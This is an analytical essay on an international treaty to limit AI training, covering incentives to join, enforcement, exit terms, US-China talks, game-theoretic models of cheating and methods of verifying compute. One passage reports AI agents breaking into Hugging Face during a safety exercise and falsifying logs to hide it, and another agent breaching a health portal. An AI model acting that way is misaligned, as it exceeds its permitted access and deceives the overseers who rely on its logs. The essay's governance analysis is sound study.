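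The United States and China would give up different things under the plan. American companies would lose their lead in AI models, which Scher and colleagues list among the plan's drawbacks. China, which is behind in making advanced chips, would have to stop trying to catch up, because the plan bans research on chip manufacture and requires American consent for any transfer of chip-making equipment. As with warhead limits under New START, the country that is behind has little reason to accept a rule that keeps it behind.

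### Reasons to join and penalties for staying out

In the pollution examples, countries that stayed out made an agreement less effective but did not make it fail. A ban on superintelligence fails if one capable country stays out and builds it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would reach the American frontier in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years.

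The main benefit of membership would be access to computing. Members could buy AI chips under supervision, and the technical body would normally approve the sale. Suppliers would normally have to refuse sales to outsiders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. As drafted, the agreement would still let outsiders rent monitored chips over the internet, which weakens the incentive to join, though members could end that access too.

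An example shows which countries would accept this offer. Suppose ordinary uses of AI chips are worth 10 to a country, and winning a race to far more powerful AI would be worth 500. A country with no chip industry gets no chips if it stays out, and its 0.5% chance of winning is worth only 2.5, so it joins to get the 10. A second country makes half the chips it needs and has a 10% chance of winning. It stays out because it gets 5 from ordinary uses and an expected 50 from the race, for a total of 55, compared with 10 if it joins.

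Now suppose the second government believes that its racing would raise the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and that it would lose 1,000 in that disaster. Staying out is then worth 5 instead of 55, so it joins. Access to chips can thus attract countries that were unlikely to compete anyway, but serious competitors will join only if they fear the race.

The draft also allows far harsher penalties than any treaty described so far. If sanctions fail, a member may sabotage another state's AI project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, whether or not that state has joined. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", so many lawyers would dispute that it permits an attack on a data centre, especially one in a country that never joined the treaty.

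Members promise not to retaliate when another member uses force under these rules. That promise is even less credible than the one about tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club, especially if the target has nuclear weapons.

### Could chip controls work like the ozone trade ban?

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders helped to bring in countries that had little other reason to join. A similar ban on AI chips looks promising. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. An outsider would struggle to replace this supply chain quickly, and because chips usually last only a few years, the ban would hurt more each year.

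Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories, so Taiwan need not be an obstacle to the proposed limits.

But the comparison with ozone fails in several ways, starting with the size of the market. Montreal's members were giving up CFCs anyway, but an AI treaty would let members keep making chips, so their companies would lose sales whenever members blocked exports to an outsider. The firms most involved in making AI hardware employ around a million people, although many of them work on other products. A large outsider could also retaliate. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban. As of November 2026, the suspension was expected to expire before the end of the month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces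 Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Each improvement in algorithms also makes the chips an outsider already has more useful, whereas CFCs did not become more dangerous per tonne as chemists learned more. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, an embargo that keeps a country to a tenth of the compute it wants would set it back by only about two years. The draft has to restrict research because members can stop chips at a border much more easily than ideas, but those restrictions would not bind outsiders.

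Governments may also see more to gain from breaking a limit on AI training than from breaking the ban on CFCs. A country that kept using CFCs gained slightly cheaper refrigerators, and substitutes soon removed even that advantage. A government that expects AI to transform its economy or armed forces may think the gains are worth any embargo. Specialised AI could replace part of what the treaty forbids, but it would not give a country the military lead that some governments hope for.

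Trager and colleagues suggested a trade penalty closer to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. States would deny chips to countries that did not meet international standards and refuse to import goods those countries had made with the help of AI. The Protocol's members found a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting substances impractical. A ban on goods made with AI would be even harder to enforce, because a customs officer would have to tell, for example, whether the designer of a car part had used an unlicensed model.

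### Ending the limits, or leaving them

Negotiators of a training limit would face the question of when it should end, which most earlier treaties avoided. Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that set a condition, such as the removal of the danger, for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Some had an end date, and the Washington Naval Treaty could end for everyone once one party gave notice. Those treaties could run for as long as the danger lasted. Supporters of a training limit usually want to allow more time for safety research, so members would keep asking whether researchers had had enough time.

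Any condition for ending the limits gives someone a reason to manipulate it. If the limits end when a panel of experts approves, companies will try to influence the panel. Finke warns that if they end after several years without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep the limits might cause one. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until methods for making AI systems safe have succeeded for years and experts agree that they work, which they think could take decades.

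Finke instead recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit. If members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but it rewards the member that most wants to resume training, since that member can block the conditions and wait for the treaty to end. Harstad's models of climate treaties support the opposite default, in which the old limits stay in force.

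The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI development, published a proposal called Plan A in 2026 that includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. Members give up less under a pause with a known end date than under an open-ended ban, which should encourage participation. However, companies would also know when to have their chips ready, so members might spend the last years of the pause preparing to race. The late start gives governments time to set up inspections and build trust. But if the compute needed for the same result kept falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ by 2035, far below every threshold in the table above.

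A five-year pause would also last longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues think the next country would need to catch up with the United States and China. It would therefore depend on other countries joining or failing to get chips. Access to computing could persuade many of them to join, but for the reasons already given, probably not a country with its own chip industry and a serious chance of taking the lead.

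The proposals differ sharply on how a single member could leave. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that was far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Finke argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. With twelve months' notice, the outsider could finish building and train for eight months while the members were still bound.

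MIRI's draft nevertheless requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. A departing country must also hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. The disagreement arises because Finke assumes that members may be unable to stop an outsider from catching up and so need to be free to respond, whereas Scher and colleagues assume that members will deny the outsider chips or destroy the ones it has.

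Neither exit rule would restrain a great power that wanted to race. The United States or China would be very unlikely to surrender its chips when it left, and the other could not force it to without risking war. Four months' notice would warn the remaining members but give them little time to rebuild their own programmes. The longer period may be more useful with smaller members, which could not defy the other parties as easily.

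### Has AI become alarming enough?

In 2023, Oliver Guest, an AI governance researcher, introduced the idea of a "risk awareness moment", a point after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. It resembles the shock to nuclear safety after Chernobyl, but could also build up gradually.

In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Later that year, another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both incidents.

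In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers and members of the public signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. More executives and employees of AI companies called for a slowdown later that year.

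Concern had spread widely by the end of 2026, but not enough among the leaders who would have to sign a treaty. President Trump described winning the AI race against China as a priority and opposed new rules that could slow AI development, though he said the authorities could step in when necessary. By Guest's definition, the moment had arrived for some of the people who build AI, but not for the two governments most needed for a treaty.

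Like other explanations based on salience, the concept is circular unless researchers measure officials' concern before negotiations begin. Still, the earlier cases suggest that a shock helps most when an agreement is nearly ready. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to write a treaty, though they accept that no government would sign it today.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which both promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to hold the next exchange by November. The main difference is that the American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI.

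The White House did not say when the channel would open, who would run it, which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to reports by the Greek site InfoCom and the Arabic site Arab48. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other.

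The American government has presented its AI talks with China as a way to manage danger while still competing. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Before the September summit, he had named out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks under discussion.

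When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but other accounts of the summit do not confirm this.

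Neither the September statements nor the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention a limit on training or any way to verify one. An incident channel requires almost nothing of either country, and each gains from it even if the other shares little. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately to prepare for a treaty, but many countries have had hotlines without limiting their weapons.

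Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship can support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Finke cites an estimate that the American lead is about seven months. A country with a small lead fears losing it during a pause, and a country slightly behind fears that a pause would make the gap permanent.

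The United States is using chip controls to hold China back rather than to attract it into an agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Exporters would need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies based in the United States were exempt. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rules took effect on the day the presidents met, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

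In principle, Washington could offer to relax these controls if China accepted a training limit. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, but only once they are no longer the most advanced. China has reason to build its own supply as fast as it can, and the more it succeeds, the less reason it will have to accept a limit in exchange for American chips.

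## Would rival AI powers keep to a training limit?

Whether the United States and China would keep to a signed limit on AI training depends first on what each could gain by cheating, and researchers disagree about that. Some see a stag hunt, in which each country keeps to the limit if it expects the other to. Others see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would cheat if it could get away with it.

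### Trust or temptation

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against Americans who want their country to race to superintelligence. It starts from two assumptions that the case for racing depends on: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

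On those assumptions, they argue, racing is dangerous even for the winner. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. It might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States.

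Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, a country gets 10 if both keep the limit, 2 if it breaks the limit while the other keeps it, 1 if both break it, and 0 if it alone keeps it (their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit their argument). With these payoffs, a government should keep the limit if it thinks the other side is more than 11% likely to do the same. They therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect, and that fear of war might be enough to enforce the limit.

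The 11% is low because S is only slightly worse than N. Yet Katzke and Futerman also treat being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst things that can happen to a state. Suppose that outcome is worth −50, and a race that a country might win or lose is worth −25 on average. The country would then have to be about 76% sure that the other side would keep to the limit before doing so itself, even though the game is still a stag hunt.

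*Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper by the economist Gan (2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma. Each country values survival at 1 and control over what happens afterwards at another 4. The countries split control equally if both pause or both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
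| This country races alone (T) | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race (N) | 40% | 1.0 |
| This country pauses alone (S) | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, a country that races alone has an 80% chance of getting 5, less its costs of 0.8, so T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose all these values for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

### How much detection is enough

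In this game, a country that secretly resumes development gets T if the other side fails to notice in time. If the other side does notice, it resumes too, and both get N. Let q be the chance of timely detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − N) = 0.7/2.2,

or about 32%. The same fraction set the lowest discount factor that deterred cheating in the repeated weapons game.

The monitoring needed for this depends on the response window. Gan assumes that inspectors find a secret programme at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. For a 12-month window, m must be 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

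Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Each gains 1.5 when both pause instead of racing, so monitoring is worthwhile for each up to a rate of 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. That is more than the 0.032 they need, so the agreement is possible.

A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a secret programme would still have a 68% chance of success. Governments might want more protection. To reduce that chance to 10%, they would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate both would pay for.

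Mutual racing is also still an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better to cheat as well. If the two countries buy all the monitoring they are willing to pay for, a secret programme is worth about 2.1 on average, less than the 2.5 from pausing, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Each country should then pause if it thinks the other is at least 36% likely to. Gan does not calculate these two figures, but they follow from his payoffs. So even when the game starts as a prisoner's dilemma, once monitoring has removed the temptation to cheat, the countries still have to convince each other that they will comply.

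### Why time runs out

In Gan's example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress initially comes from absorbing the leader's existing discoveries. This diffusion slows as the gap closes, and the follower then depends on its own slower research. The leader therefore has 12 months to respond before the follower catches up.

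The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. They stop advancing their models but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
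|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement can be supported only until month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time reaches 6.89 months (0.383/0.056, using unrounded figures), even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

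Different terms can move that date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can be supported |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the leader would resume training on schedule before a cheating rival could catch up, so the game-theoretic model no longer applies.

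Matched safety research helps by making mutual restraint safer. If the follower does as much as the leader during the pause, the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint falls from 10% to 6.8% in Gan's model. This raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and leaves T unchanged, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is worth more. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

None of these changes comes close to the five years of Plan A's pause. A limit on the number of chips might do more, because the clock in Gan's model would stop if computing power stopped growing. But better algorithms would have much the same effect as more chips. If the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty is right, the compute needed for a given AI model falls by a factor of three each year, while the compute in Gan's model grows by a factor of four. A treaty that froze the number of chips but did not restrict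 research would therefore slow the clock without stopping it.

The dates also depend on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes its paused models. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. If only that final stage matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. Being overtaken earlier is a problem only if a country can exploit a temporary lead, for example in war or cyberattacks.

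The benefit of a pause depends far more on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme than on most of the terms that negotiators would argue about. In the simulation, racing at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 24-month pause by both countries reduces that to 7% if the first to finish can end the danger, but only to 79% if it cannot.

### How dangerous is racing alone?

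The two views of the game differ partly over how likely racing alone is to cause a catastrophe. Gan's example uses a 20% risk, which makes T 3.2. If the risk were r, T would be 5(1 − r) − 0.8. When r is above 34%, T is less than C = 2.5, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt even without monitoring. Gan does not make this calculation, but it uses his formula and his other values.

Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe fall on both sides of 34%. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of a series of reports on safeguards built into AI chips, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% or more for a world without coordination, partly because a race could also cause a great-power war. The AI Futures Project's scenario, which Gan uses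 for his simulation, gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. A government would be tempted to cheat if it believed Aarne and Petrie's estimate, but probably not if it believed the AI Futures Project's.

The value of winning also matters. Even with a 20% risk, T would be below C if control were worth less than 2, rather than 4. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments want security rather than dominance, which similarly lowers the value of winning. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their conclusion depends as much on what governments want as on how dangerous the technology is. Better safety research could settle some of the disagreement about risk, but it would reveal little about how much a rival government wants to win.

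A more dangerous race can make a treaty harder to enforce. Deterrence works only if a country that catches the other cheating would really resume its own programme. For that, its payoff when both race (N) must be higher than its payoff from holding back while the other cheats (S). With Gan's other values unchanged, N falls below S when the risk in a two-sided race exceeds about 53%. The victim would then rather wait and hope that the cheat succeeds safely. If the cheat knows this, detection won't deter it.

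Gan finds this problem when he replaces the risks he chose with those from the simulation, 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. At first the threat to resume isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. The hardest case for a treaty may therefore be one where governments think racing would be deadly if both did it but fairly safe if only one did.

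### Rivals of similar strength

In Gan's model, cooperation is harder when the two countries have equal compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it relies on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the two countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

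If the two countries' models are equally good, a secret programme immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. The other country's time to respond then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can be sustained until month 12.4, but if it is six months, the agreement can never start.

A different problem arises if the leader is stronger and expects 55% of the control after an open race instead of half. The follower then gains less from a pause that preserves the same division, so it is more tempted to cheat, and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. A large technical lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it also gives the follower less reason to comply if it increases the share of control the leader expects to win.

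A leading country can make restraint worthwhile for a lagging one by sharing other technology with it. *The IAEA Solution* models a self-enforcing pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two countries.

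Inspections would also show rivals how close their race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how such knowledge affects safety. In the model, two states of different ability each choose how much to spend on safety. Spending more makes a disaster less likely if that state wins, but reduces its chance of winning.

The danger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the better programme wins. If state i's performance is kᵢ and its rival's is kⱼ, it wins with probability

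1/(1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))),

where m now measures decisiveness rather than monitoring. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning, so cutting safety to gain that lead achieves little. With m = 50, the same lead gives it a chance of over 99%.

States that learn they are far apart in capability may compete less, because neither expects the laggard to catch up. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' abilities is safer overall than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive. They expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and ever larger training runs may fit that description.

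This risk arises if a training limit fails, and it is not a reason to avoid inspections. While the pause lasts, knowing that a rival is close need not make either side less safe. If the pause collapses, two near-equal countries will start racing with detailed knowledge of each other's position. The model covers a single race, so we cannot use it to tell whether the same openness would have prevented the collapse.

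### Locked chips or monitored chips

Countries could monitor how each other's chips are used, or install chips that block prohibited work. Aarne and Petrie compare the two approaches for a proposed secure processor that would be attached to each AI chip. In a verification agreement, the processor would only prove what the chip had been used for. In a ruleset agreement, it would also block forbidden work, such as training above a compute threshold, and no country could change the rules alone.

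Locked chips may give a successful cheat a larger lead than a verification agreement would. If one country secretly finds a way to disable the locks, it can start training at once, while the other may need months to unlock its own chips. Under a verification agreement, the second country can respond as soon as it detects the violation, because its chips aren't locked.

Aarne and Petrie test how much this matters with a simple game in which mutual restraint is worth 1 and losing a race is worth nothing. Cheating doesn't pay if

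W × (1 − r) × v < 1,

where W is the value of winning, r is the risk of catastrophe in a race, and v is the chance that the first country to cheat wins. If W is 1.5 and r is 10%, the agreement holds as long as v is below 74%. If monitoring left the first cheat with a 60% chance of winning and broken locks gave it 80%, only the verification agreement would hold.

The result depends heavily on how much countries want to win. If W is 2, v has to be below 56%, only slightly better than even odds. If the risk is high enough, cheating is unattractive whatever the odds. Aarne and Petrie put that level of risk at 1/W, but their formula gives 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5 and one half when W is 2.

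Their game also treats losing to a rival as just as bad as a global catastrophe. They acknowledge that governments would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which would make cheating somewhat more tempting, because racing and losing would then be worth something.

But verification agreements leave each country with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so if one cheats, both can switch to dangerous training immediately. Locks would slow that race if they still worked. They would also be better than monitoring if a violation lasting only hours could give a country a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie do not think this is currently plausible. Their case for monitoring is fairly strong as long as neither country can win before the other responds, which is also what Gan's response window measures.

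### What inspectors could check

The chips are the easiest thing to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes them. Future chips could also report their approximate location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Cheats could fake the location if they extracted the secret key that identifies a chip.

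Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips and a country could spread a secret project over many ordinary-looking buildings. Satellites and spies would still help check whether a country had declared all its sites.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to check what the chips are being used for. In the method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records all its work and inspectors rerun a sample of it. The operator then has to show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden training run.

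The records would have to be very complete. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s has 7.2 million hours of chip time in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 270,000 hours of chip time, less than 4% of the month's total. If just 1% of the chip time went unaccounted for each month, the operator could use it to complete such a run in four months.

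Limits on the connections between chips could make this easier. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be fast enough for a model to answer questions in text but too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the company's code.

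Countries would still worry about revealing secrets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a way to check computations while keeping them private. A data centre would regularly publish short codes that commit it to particular data without revealing the data. Later, it would send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Programs there would confirm that the data matched the codes, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result.

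Some AI chips already have features that could produce these codes. Another option is to put separate recording devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers could perhaps build and install these within months, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough data centres. Separate devices are also simpler, so both countries could examine them more easily. The cost and difficulty of the cable method still need research.

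Harack and colleagues judge that countries cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart find that most verification methods need years of research. They suggest that physical access can often replace missing technology, but that would bring back the risk of exposing secrets. A government that wanted an agreement soon would probably have to accept more intrusive inspections than one that had prepared for years.

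These timescales are a problem for Gan's more hopeful cases. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement in his example last more than a year longer, but negotiators cannot write cheaper technology into a treaty if nobody has developed it. His model also assumes that every finding is true and public, and the only cost of monitoring it includes is the resources spent on it. False alarms and exposed secrets would both make the agreement harder to sustain.

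### What would escape them

Inspectors would struggle most to detect better training methods, which MIRI's draft treaty tries to restrict. Harack and colleagues focus on compute because it is physical, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to control. A researcher who finds a better method may leave no visible evidence until somebody uses it.

Small and scattered training runs are the other main gap. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Companies usually train in a few big data centres because that is more efficient, but a government trying to hide a violation would accept some inefficiency. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small sites.

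This weakens part of Katzke and Futerman's case. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to detect because it would need enormous data centres that look different from civilian ones. They also think states could keep it apart from military systems, so inspections would reveal few other secrets. They acknowledge that control would be harder if training were spread across sites or algorithms became much better. Harack and colleagues assume that both will happen and still expect verification to become possible, but only with equipment that does not yet exist on the necessary scale.

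Military computing is difficult for a different reason: a country might let inspectors examine a commercial data centre but refuse access to one that serves its intelligence agencies. If those sites were exempt, a government could train a forbidden model there. Harack and colleagues designed their privacy methods for such cases, but both militaries would have to trust the methods. The researchers are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons.

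People may reveal violations that monitoring of the machines misses. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about research that uses few chips. These methods could help deter cheating even if each person is unlikely to expose it, because Gan's example requires only a modest detection rate. Suppose ten people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 4% chance of exposing it in time. Together they have about a 34% chance, just enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause. But a government could choose loyal staff or threaten their families, and Harack and colleagues consider evidence from people too unreliable to support an agreement by itself.
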